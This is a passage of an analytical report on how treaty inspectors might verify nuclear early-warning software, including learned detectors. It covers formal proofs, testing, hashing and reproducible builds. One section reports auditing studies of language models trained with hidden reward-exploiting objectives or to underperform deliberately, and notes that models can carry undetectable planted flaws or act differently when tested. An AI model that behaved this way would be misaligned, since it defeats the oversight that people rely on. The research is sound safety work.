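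seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the assumptions, because that is where faults can still occur. The proof takes the assembly code to be correct, as Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind the kernel, acknowledges. It also takes the hardware to work as documented. Memory management, one of the more complicated jobs of an operating system, mostly lies outside the kernel and so outside the proof. The specification may also be too coarse to exclude covert channels, which are hidden routes by which one program can leak information to another. The seL4 project adds that users may expect things of the kernel that no proved property captures. Anyone worried about the proof, seL4's developers advise, should worry about the assumptions instead.

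In an early account, Trustworthy Systems reported a 200,000-line proof covering 7,500 lines of C, about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Estimates of the labour depend on what they include. Trustworthy Systems counted about 25 person-years for design, documentation, implementation and verification. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* gives about 22 person-years for the verification tasks. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes a new operating system built on seL4, gives about 12 person-years and estimates the cost at $350 a line. The lowest figure seems to leave out the tools and proof libraries that the team had to build first.

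A national warning system is much larger. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of missile attack, had 84 computers with more than 10 million instructions in total. An instruction is not equivalent to a line of C, so any comparison is rough, but if five instructions made a line, a proof at $350 a line would cost $700 million. The cost would probably be higher, because *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification.

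That relationship favours small components. If engineers can cut a specification into ten equal, independent parts, each takes a hundredth of the original effort, and all ten together take a tenth. A treaty could therefore require proofs only for a few short components, such as the one that checks for radar confirmation, and accept weaker evidence for the rest. Based on the effort required to verify seL4, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* similarly favours verifying selected modules instead of entire applications.

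Automation is also reducing the labour. Newer projects increasingly use provers that search for proofs automatically, and language models have begun to write proofs. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed for automated proving, 44 per cent in Verus, which works with the Rust language, and 27 per cent in the proof assistant Lean. Models have improved since, but these tasks were far smaller than a kernel, so the results don't show that a model could verify a warning system.

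Inspectors could accept a proof written by a machine as readily as one written by a person, because the proof checker examines every step either way. But if the host also let a model write the specification, the model might produce one so weak that a dangerous program satisfies it, and the checker would still accept the proof.

### How the US Air Force checks its own launch software

American practice shows how much access a thorough check needs, even when the checkers and the programmers work for the same government. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual amended in 2022, covers software that handles data to target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon. It doesn't cover the sensors and programs that detect an attack, so applying its lessons to warning software means extrapolating from launch software. The Air Force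 was rewriting the manual in June 2025, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), so some details may have changed.

The most demanding check in the manual is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. It is meant to ensure that software performs its authorised functions "and nothing else". Reviewers doing lesser checks assume that any fault is an honest mistake, but the cross-check team also looks for sabotage and has to protect its own work against it.

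Proving that software does nothing beyond its intended function is hard for the same reason that testing the counting detector is hard. In a proposal on the research-funding site Inknowvation, the American contractor Analytic Design Laboratories describes a missile that must not launch without the right codes. Testers can easily confirm that the missile launches when it receives the codes. To confirm that nothing else will launch it, they would have to rule out every other way of triggering a launch, and engineers conventionally call such requirements untestable.

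The Air Force manual therefore gives the checking team a great deal:

- The team examines all the source code, including code that other programs generated, and the manual says this code should be "intelligible and easily audited". Design documents can help but can't be the only basis for a judgement.
- It obtains its own copies of the programming tools from the original suppliers, rebuilds the software, and compares the result bit for bit with what the developers delivered.
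- It runs the final checks on production hardware or a demonstrably equivalent simulation, using data that represent real operations.
- It can ask for neighbouring software if it sees a possible effect on safety, and its work extends throughout the weapon's development.

The rules on independence are just as strict. The team and the developers can't belong to the same company, and within government they can't share a superior below the head of a major command or agency. A member who leaves the team can't join the developers for at least three years. The team also keeps its test methods from the developers and reports suspected sabotage directly to the Air Force's safety authority. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) found that officials certifying the F-35A to carry a nuclear bomb had trouble interpreting these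 rules.

Such work is expensive. ExecutiveBiz's *Northrop to Test USAF Hardware, Software for Nuclear Safety Compliance* reports a $99.1 million contract for independent checks on the Minuteman III missile, including cross-check analysis and other software and hardware tests. The American military pays this much even though its own contractors wrote the software and it can demand the design records.

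The manual also sets limits on the software, and several of them would suit a treaty. Programs may not modify their own instructions. The final command to launch or release a weapon requires two distinct human actions that nobody could perform by accident. For one component, which translates addresses in certain memory chips, the manual accepts a test of every possible combination of addresses, so exhaustive checking is an accepted method for at least some nuclear software. The manual's definition of software also includes parameters and data files that affect a weapon's operation. A trained network's parameters seem to fit that definition, and it is hard to see how an auditor could understand millions of them.

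The Air Force runs the software as well as reading its code. The manual says that methods that run it are more likely to detect anomalous behaviour, particularly in complex systems. A foreign inspector with a printout, a few days and no right to run the software would have a small fraction of what American checkers consider necessary.

### Code written to deceive its readers

Air Force programmers have good reason to write code that their checkers can follow, but a state that meant to cheat would want code that only appeared easy to follow. The Underhanded C Contest, an annual competition, asked programmers to write code of this kind, which looked innocent but hid a malicious function. For the 2015 contest, its organiser, the computer engineer Scott Craver of Binghamton University, worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative to set a problem from arms control.

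Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest wrote a function that compared readings from a device scanning a warhead for fissile material, such as plutonium, with a second set of data. The Register's *Winning Underhand C Contest code silently tricks nuke inspectors* (2016) explains that the function had to return 1 if the two sets matched within a given threshold and 0 if they were too unlike. Inspectors might rely on such a function to confirm that an object presented as a warhead really was one. Entrants had to hide behavior in the function that would undermine this check without alarming anyone who read the code. Linus Åkesson, a Swedish programmer, won the $1,000 prize, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* announced.

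The contest shows that a short function with a clear purpose can hide a fault while looking harmless, and a warning program has far more places to hide one. It doesn't show how often a careful reviewer would be fooled, because the judges knew that every entry hid something and chose the one they liked best. They were not unsuspecting experts reviewing a mixture of honest and dishonest programs.

Formal verification is a better defence here than reading the code more closely. The comparison function's specification fits in a sentence, and an attempt to prove that the function meets it would fail if the function ever accepted readings that didn't match, provided the proof modelled the programming language accurately. An even simpler remedy for a warhead scanner is for the two states to write the software together and keep it very short. They can't do that with a launch detector that one of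 them already owns and wants to keep secret.

### Would reading the code have prevented the false alarms?

Reading the code would clearly have helped in only one of four famous false alarms, all from warning systems that, as far as anyone knows, had no learned components. SIPRI describes rule-based software as "predictable and transparent", which suggests that people can find its faults by reading it. The four cases are a biased test of that idea, because faults that reviewers caught in time never caused an alarm, but they do show what kinds of fault reviewers miss.

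The first alarm came on 5 October 1960, when echoes from the Moon, rising over Norway, caused a new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland to indicate a missile attack. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and a radar designed to detect objects a few thousand kilometres away has sent many more pulses by then. If it treats the late echo as the echo of its latest pulse, the Moon appears much closer than it is. By the usual account, officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

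An inspector reading the radar's logic would have found a correct formula for distance. The fault was the assumption that every echo came from the most recent pulse, which holds for missiles within range but not for the Moon. Radar engineers already knew about ambiguous echoes in 1960, so an expert looking for that assumption might well have questioned it. But the radar's builders were experts too, and apparently none of them had allowed for such a strong echo from so far away. A formal proof would not have helped unless someone had thought to include distant objects in the specification.

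The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that the false alarm of 9 November 1979 woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, who was about to telephone Jimmy Carter when he learned it was false. According to GAO, the test data that caused the alarm had entered the live system by accident. The programs that processed the data and displayed an attack were working properly, and nobody could have learned from reading them that a test would be running that night.

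The problem was that NORAD tested software on the computers it used to watch for missiles. It fixed this with a separate test site, which cost $16 million. An inspector could have spotted the danger by asking how and where staff tested new programs, but would have needed to see operating procedures and equipment as well as code. A very alert reader of the code might also have asked how it distinguished test messages from real ones.

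A faulty chip was the immediate cause of the false alert on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and bomber crews were soon starting their engines. In their report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the error to the way NORAD checked its communication lines. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. The chip was in the equipment that assembled these messages, and it changed some of the zeros to 2s at random.

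Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. On 6 June NORAD reproduced the error by running the system in the same configuration, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Someone reading the code could have noticed that no program compared the outgoing message with the data that went into it. Reading the code could not have revealed the broken chip, and a formal proof would have assumed that the chip worked. GAO blamed "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages", and in later testimony GAO (1985) listed lax test procedures as a cause alongside the faulty chip. NORAD wrote programs to trace each message through its preparation and changed the line check so that it no longer resembled an attack warning.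 It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, since Hart and Goldwater note that it previously had no way of knowing. A reviewer could have prompted these repairs before the chip failed by asking what would happen if one digit changed on its way out.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is harder to judge, because Moscow has published no official inquiry and the explanation comes from interviews and technical histories. The Oko system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. By these accounts, its satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. Near the autumn equinox, the same angle let high clouds reflect sunlight into a sensor.

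Someone reading the detection rules would presumably have found that they did what their designers intended. To predict the alarm, the reader would also have needed to know the satellites' orbits, the sun's position at that time of year, the detector's sensitivity and how high clouds reflect light, and would have needed a reason to consider these together. American operators faced a milder form of the same problem. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they called 147 conferences to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. After an American radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile in October 1979, GAO concluded that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

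Soviet engineers reportedly dealt with the cloud reflections by comparing Oko's reports with those of a satellite in a different orbit, which would view the same clouds from another angle. A reviewer reading the original code might have found that it made no such comparison, and could have recommended one without knowing that clouds could cause false reports.

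## What inspectors could establish about a learned model

Inspectors can fully check some learned components. They could check the sixteen-parameter network as fully as the four-line rule, because it has the same 21 bits of input and they could run it on every combination. The results would include the roughly 7,600 alarms without radar confirmation, among them the one for the refinery fire. The test would show that the network breaks the radar condition, and on exactly which inputs, even if the inspectors understood none of its parameters. If the host retrained the network and a repeat of the test found no such alarms, the inspectors could be certain that the new version met the condition, again assuming that the file they receive is the one that runs.

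### Images, and what counts as a launch

A satellite's detection software works on images, which are far larger than 21 bits. A 256 by 256 infrared image at 16 bits a pixel has 1,048,576 bits, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible images, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of them would look like static, and no sensor will ever record them, but nobody can list the ones a sensor might record.

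A proof can cover more cases than any computer could test, but it needs a specification. The inspectors' specification for the toy network was that it must not raise an alarm unless the radar bit is 1. An image detector should raise an alarm if and only if the image shows a missile launch, but nobody knows how to write "shows a missile launch" as an exact condition on 65,536 brightness values. Engineers use machine learning for such tasks largely because they can collect examples of things they can't define.

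Hand-written image-processing software also takes an enormous input and lacks the same definition. Engineers can specify each step of a conventional detector, so inspectors could in principle confirm that the software raises an alarm exactly when a point of a given brightness follows one of the stored missile profiles. A proof about the code cannot establish whether every such point is a missile, or whether every missile produces one. That requires validation.

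The learned detector has no equivalent of the rule-based detector's statement about bright points, because its condition for an alarm is whatever its parameters compute. Written rules let inspectors see exactly what the software looks for, which would be useful under a treaty. But the rules don't show that the software recognises an attack, and the learned detector may well be better at recognising one.

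Inspectors could also ask for narrower conditions that don't require a definition of a launch. For example, a brighter source must never cancel an alarm. The signs of the toy network's parameters are enough to prove this. Raising the intensity can only lower the three hidden units or leave them at zero, and lowering them can only raise the score. The same argument works for duration. The counting detector would have failed that condition because its ten-bit counter could overflow.

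A fixed rule placed after the network, like the one that combined the three classifiers' votes, can guarantee that the radar condition holds whatever the network does, but the network could still miss a real launch.

### Proving something about every input

Suppose inspectors want to prove that the toy network never raises an alarm without radar when the intensity is 900 or less. With x₃ = 0 and x₁ no greater than 0.9, h₃ is 1.3 minus at most 0.81 for intensity and 0.41 for duration, so it is at least 0.08. The score starts at 0.1, and subtracting 2.3 times h₃ lowers it by at least 0.18. The other two hidden units can only lower it further, so the score is negative for all 922,624 such inputs. Inspectors can prove this in four lines of arithmetic without testing each input.

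Tools for verifying neural networks calculate bounds in much the same way, layer by layer. In a larger network, the bounds get looser with each layer until they are too loose to settle the question, and the tool has to check separate cases. A hidden unit of this type, called a ReLU, is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its value along unchanged. Once the tool assumes which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations that standard methods solve quickly. Three hidden units give at most eight cases, and 300 give at most 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

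Researchers first verified a network of that size on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed the right advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. As an early prototype, they trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

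*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to networks of ReLUs. The program lets some units temporarily hold inconsistent values and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repeated repairs fail. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off, so it avoided checking almost all of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

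The researchers checked ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks. Their verification program proved that none of the 42 networks tested advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. It took more than five hours to prove that one network always advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left. For a property about distant, slower aircraft, the program succeeded on 41 networks and ran out of time on four. It also ran out of time trying to prove that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are well separated in height.

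After about 11 hours, the program found a fault in one network. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network was supposed to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again, but the program found an input that produced something else. Signs of this discrepancy with the table had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

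Katz and colleagues also expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and slower. This was false for 35 of the 36 networks for which the program reached an answer. The behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the expectation had been wrong. Engineers can drop a mistaken requirement, but if a treaty had contained this one, inspectors would have had to report 35 violations by a system that was working as intended.

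Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledge that their proofs therefore fall short of a guarantee. The proofs also cover only what the networks advise, and don't show that aircraft following the advice will avoid colliding. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition that checks networks inside the systems they control, which is closer to what a treaty partner would care about.

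If these results apply to nuclear warning, they probably apply to components late in the chain. Software that estimates a missile's target from its track's speed, heading and height has a few inputs with physical meanings, like ACAS Xu, and engineers have equations to compare it with. The image detector at the start of the chain doesn't have such inputs, and engineers have no comparable equations for it.

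### Why no tool is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check. Here the question is whether some input breaks the property, and the evidence is that input, which a checker can run through the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

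The proof turns a well-known NP-complete puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses, each containing three conditions, and has to set a number of true-or-false variables so that at least one condition in every clause is true. Write 1 for a true condition and 0 for a false one. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause:

```
y = 1 − max(0,  1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))
```

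If all three conditions are false, y is 0. If any of them is true, y is 1, however many there are. An output unit adds up the y values of all the clauses. With 50 clauses, the total reaches 50 only if some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. So a tool that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 50 could also solve any such puzzle quickly. (An additional part of the network deals with inputs between 0 and 1.)

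The result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to check, as most of the ACAS Xu queries were. It also isn't specific to learned software, because someone could write the same puzzle as an ordinary program without loops. In one respect, a frozen network of this kind is easier to check than programs in general. It performs a fixed series of steps and always finishes, so a method for checking it always exists, though it may take too long to be practical. Rice's theorem shows that no such method works for all programs.

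### What the tools can do now

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures progress by giving every tool the same networks, properties and time limits. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Three of the tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each, although some of these queries had originally taken days or never finished. The table gives the best tool's results on a few of the sets.

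| Network | Input values | Parameters | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Medium-sized image classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

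The winning tool's developers supplied the queries about the vision transformers and the medium-sized classifier, and they had removed many easy ones, so the queries are not a fair sample of real problems. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers use the same general design as chatbots but are tiny by comparison, and the best tool still failed on more than a third of the queries about them. It solved every query about a classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those queries changed only a single pixel.

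Most of the image queries take one picture that the network classifies correctly and check whether it gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly, which avoids having to define a cat or a road sign. In the transformer queries, each of the 3,072 brightness values may change by up to 1/255 of the full range, roughly one level in an ordinary digital picture. Counting only whole levels, one proof covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, far too many to test individually. But those images are all nearly indistinguishable from the original, and they make up fewer than one in 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ of the possible images of that size. Another set of queries checks whether a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

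For a launch detector, a proof of this kind would show that slight sensor noise can't hide one particular recorded launch. This is useful, but it wouldn't cover a launch seen through different cloud, or a patch of cloud that nobody has recorded.

Verification tools are often better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. One set of queries tested whether networks that correctly classified between 82 and 96 per cent of German road signs in ordinary tests would give the same answer under small changes in brightness. The only tool to score on this set solved 43 of the 45 queries, and in all 43 it found a change that altered the answer. Accuracy in ordinary tests evidently didn't make those networks robust. An inspector who finds such a case has strong evidence, because the host can run the network on the same image and see the result.

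Some researchers have tried to specify whole families of images. They train a second network, a generator, to draw a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other inputs that vary the surroundings. They join this generator to the network that estimates the distance and check the two together. The combined network has only five inputs, and three tools solved all 21 of its queries. A state could conceivably build a similar generator for rocket plumes, with inputs for the launch site, the angle and the cloud, and prove that its detector recognises every plume the generator can draw. Inspectors would still face the validation problem, because they would have to decide whether the generator draws real launches accurately, but they could at least look at the images it produces.

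Inspectors would also need to know whether to trust the verification tool. One set of 50 queries in the 2025 competition, proposed by the team behind the winning tool, had a hidden violation of the property in every query. The winning tool found all 50. The tool that came second overall wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and the fourth-place tool wrongly reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found violations that appeared on one type of computer and not on another, because the machines round numbers differently. As a longer-term goal, they want tools to produce proofs that others can check, as proof assistants already do for code.

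The next VNN-COMP took place in Lisbon in July 2026. Its report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), cites new work on detecting false proofs, so researchers evidently still regard them as a problem.

### How much a clean test record proves

If nobody can prove that a detector works, inspectors can still test it many times. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of cases, and testers draw n cases independently from the same range that it will meet in service. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians ask which p would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

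```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability of about three in a thousand, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 4.7 million trials.

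Even a bound of one false alarm per million decisions is not very reassuring for a system that runs continuously. A detector that makes a decision every ten seconds makes more than three million a year, so that bound would still allow about three false alarms annually. To show by observation alone that false alarms happen less than once a century, a state would need the equivalent of 300 years of operation without one.

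States have many recordings of harmless scenes, but these provide far fewer independent trials than frames. Successive frames show the same clouds, so a million frames may be worth only a few thousand trials. Sunlight striking clouds at an angle that occurs only near an equinox reportedly caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and ten years of recordings would include only twenty equinoxes.

Missed attacks are much harder to test for, because testers have recordings of missile tests and space launches but none of a mass attack. If a state had 3,000 recordings and its detector recognised every one, the 3/n formula would give an upper bound on the miss rate of one in a thousand. The formula assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the real ones, so the bound would apply only to launches like those recorded, which are mostly single missiles from known sites. An attacker might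 choose to fire hundreds at once, use a new type of missile, or wait for weather that the detector handles badly.

Testers can simulate as many attacks as they want. Before the ACAS Xu networks, developers of collision-avoidance systems ran 1.5 million simulated encounters as part of certification, a number that Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for the networks. If none of those encounters had produced a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been two in a million for encounters like those simulated. Aircraft developers can compare their simulators with extensive records of air traffic. But a simulator of nuclear attacks would rest on its designers' assumptions about the enemy, probably the same ones they used to train the detector.

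Under a treaty, the host might also know the test cases in advance and could train the detector on them, in which case a perfect score would show very little. Inspectors would have to bring cases that the host's engineers had never seen, and those cases would presumably have to match the format and noise of a secret sensor.

All of this applies equally to rule-based software that inspectors can only test from outside. If they can also read the rules, they have some idea of which unusual cases to try.

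### Looking for flaws inside the model

Inspectors could try to work out what a network's parts do instead of testing it from outside. Mechanistic interpretability research attempts this by translating trained networks into components that people can understand. The toy network is small enough to analyze this way. Its unit h₃ mostly acts as a penalty for missing radar, and the penalty shrinks to nothing as the source gets brighter and lasts longer, which explains the false alarm at the refinery.

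In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, doubt that this works for the models that armed forces are likely to use. They compare AI with earlier arms control, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Trained experts could repeat the measurement and compare it with an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour in advance, and that interpretability can't yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

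The claim comes from a position paper, not an experiment, and is too broad for small networks. Reluplex found an input for which an ACAS Xu network gave faulty advice, and that was evidence of this kind because anyone can run the network on the same input and see the result. The claim does seem right for an image classifier with millions of parameters.

Blind audits give a more direct measure of what examiners can find. One team plants a flaw in a model, and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. In early 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, led by Samuel Marks, trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the software that scores answers during training. Three of the four auditing teams identified the objective, and all three could examine the model's parameters and training data. The fourth team failed to identify it and could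 only question the model and read its answers.

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of an exercise in which one team prepared five language models and trained some of them to perform below their real ability in certain circumstances. The auditors could not reliably identify those models.

Four teams and five models are very small samples, and both exercises used language models, so the findings carry over only loosely to a launch detector. A detector has far fewer kinds of behaviour to search through, which should help, but an auditor can't question it in plain language. The difference in access is probably the most relevant finding for a treaty. A state would be reluctant to give foreigners the recordings that it used to train a warning system, since these would reveal what its satellites can detect. Without them, inspectors would be closer to the position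 of the team that failed. (They might not get the parameters either, although cryptographic methods could let a host prove some properties without disclosing them.)

Theoretical work also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a flaw that no efficient examination would find. Some advanced language models behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

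### How aviation regulators plan to certify learned software

Aviation regulators must decide whether to approve learned software that they can't fully verify, and their plans show what a cooperative inspection might involve. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work together with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The work builds on EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

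Under this approach, the applicant assembles evidence about how it built and tested the model, instead of proving that the model is always correct. In a paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", meaning the conditions in which the applicant says it will work. The evidence includes written requirements, robustness tests, control over which version is in use, and performance monitoring. Applicants also have to show how they collected, selected and labelled the data, and whether the data represent the conditions the system will meet.

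Formal verification can supply part of this evidence. One network in the competition estimates an aircraft part's remaining life. Collins Aerospace, an American manufacturer, contributed it partly to give researchers a realistic aviation problem. The tools had to check, among other properties, whether moderate errors in the sensor readings don't change the estimate too much and whether certain ranges of readings always lead to an estimate within an expected range. Six of the seven tools solved every query in this set. Engineers could write similar conditions for some warning software.

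Two features of aviation certification don't carry over well to nuclear warning systems. A manufacturer can declare that its system works in daylight and clear weather, and the regulator can then forbid its use in fog. An early-warning system's domain has to include a nuclear attack, for which no representative data exist, and its owner can't exclude conditions an enemy might choose. The regulator also has more power than a treaty inspector. A manufacturer needs the certificate before it can sell the aircraft, so it has a strong reason to open its records, whereas a nuclear-armed state can put a warning system into service without anyone else's approval.

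## Confirming that the inspected software is what runs, and that nothing else does

A proof about a launch detector helps a treaty partner only if that detector is the one in use. Inspectors would have to confirm that the file they examined is the one on the warning computers (identity), that it stays there after they leave (persistence), and that no other system does the same job elsewhere (completeness). Engineers have good methods for confirming identity and weaker ones for confirming persistence. Inspectors would depend mostly on their own governments' intelligence to confirm completeness.

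### Fingerprinting a file

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 64 characters whether the input is one sentence or a million lines of code. The same input always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. Here are the first sixteen characters of the hashes for a sentence without and with its full stop:

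```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog     d7a8fbb307d78094...
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.    ef537f25c895bfa7...
```

In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes that inspectors hash a system's code at the end of an inspection and keep the hash as a record, so they don't have to take the code with them. If they hash the code again on a later visit and get a different result, someone has changed it.

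To defeat this check, a host would need two programs with the same hash, a legitimate one to show the inspectors and another to run. Since the host writes both, it could look for a matching pair before the inspectors arrive. With SHA-256, the search would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and a machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years. Mittelsteadt's estimate of "perhaps decades" for the best functions is much too low. Researchers have broken older hash functions, though, so a long-lasting treaty would need a way to replace its original one.

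The hash of a very short file can reveal its contents, although Mittelsteadt also says that inspectors can keep a hash without putting secrets at risk. An inspector who knew the form of the four-line rule but not its two thresholds could hash all 1,048,576 possible versions in about a second and see which one matched. The host can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the file before anyone hashes it.

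A bigger difficulty is that inspectors have to trust the machine that calculates the hash. If they ask a warning computer to hash its own software, a dishonest host can program it to display the expected answer. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes two subtler tricks. In the first, the computer supplies a clean file whenever someone copies it for examination, but runs a different one. Inspectors can defeat this by shutting the computer down and reading its storage directly. In the second, the computer keeps the clean file in storage but alters the program as it loads, so inspectors must also check the operating system and start-up software. Even then, they have to trust that the processor reads from the storage they examined and carries out the instructions it finds there.

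Rule-based software has no advantage over learned software in any of this. A frozen model's parameters are a file, and a hash covers them just as it covers code. Changing the toy network's 1.3 to 1.4 would alter the hash as completely as raising the rule's threshold from 600 to 601. Size hardly matters. The 138 million parameters of the large image classifier in the verification competition take up about 550 megabytes, which a laptop can hash in a few seconds. Inspectors could confirm that a network is the same one they tested last year without knowing how it works.

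### From source code to running program

Inspectors read source code, which a compiler translates into the executable that the computer runs, a long string of machine instructions that few people can read. A host could show inspectors one set of source code and install an executable made from another. Outsiders can also tamper with software during the build, the step that turns source code into an executable. In an attack discovered in December 2020, they inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' Orion software at this step and used it to reach several branches of the US government.

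The usual remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical executable (Lamb and Zacchiroli, *Reproducible Builds*, 2021). Inspectors could then compile the source code on their own computer and compare the hash of the result with that of the installed file. The US Air Force's cross-check teams already rebuild nuclear software in this way. According to *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025), some US federal contracts also require vendors to hand over source code so agencies can build it themselves.

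Builds often differ for trivial reasons. Many tools write the date or the name of the working folder into the executable, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Engineers can remove these differences with patience. Developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, build each package twice in deliberately different conditions, with the second computer's clock set 18 months ahead. After seven years of work, more than 95 per cent of over 30,000 packages were reproducible.

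Reproducible builds are rare where nobody insists on them. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments of programs that run in protected areas of a processor and whose security depends on this comparison. The developers had published both the source code and a reference to compare with for only 27 of them. The researchers reproduced ten of those 27, but needed unpublished information from the developers for three of the ten. Ten of the twelve developers they interviewed said they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility. None of these developers had a treaty to comply with, and most of the technical obstacles have known solutions, so a state could probably make new warning software reproducible if it had agreed to.

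*Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) reports on an attempt to rebuild 18,904 past versions of Android apps. The older versions became harder to rebuild as the surrounding tools changed, mostly because components they needed had disappeared. The two sides would therefore have to store the compiler and every other component needed for the build, along with the source code, at the first inspection.

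A frozen model's parameters avoid this problem, because a computer loads them as they are. Only the short program that does the arithmetic needs compiling. But to confirm where the parameters came from, inspectors would have to repeat the training with the same secret recordings, random starting values and rounding.

### Who checks the compiler?

Rebuilding a program doesn't help if the compiler has been tampered with. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that a compiler can add malicious code to the programs it translates without leaving any trace in their source code or its own. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they didn't create themselves. He added that such tampering is harder to detect at lower levels of a computer, and that in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, it would be "almost impossible to detect".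 Inspectors who rebuilt a detector with the host's own compiler could reproduce the hidden code exactly and get matching hashes.

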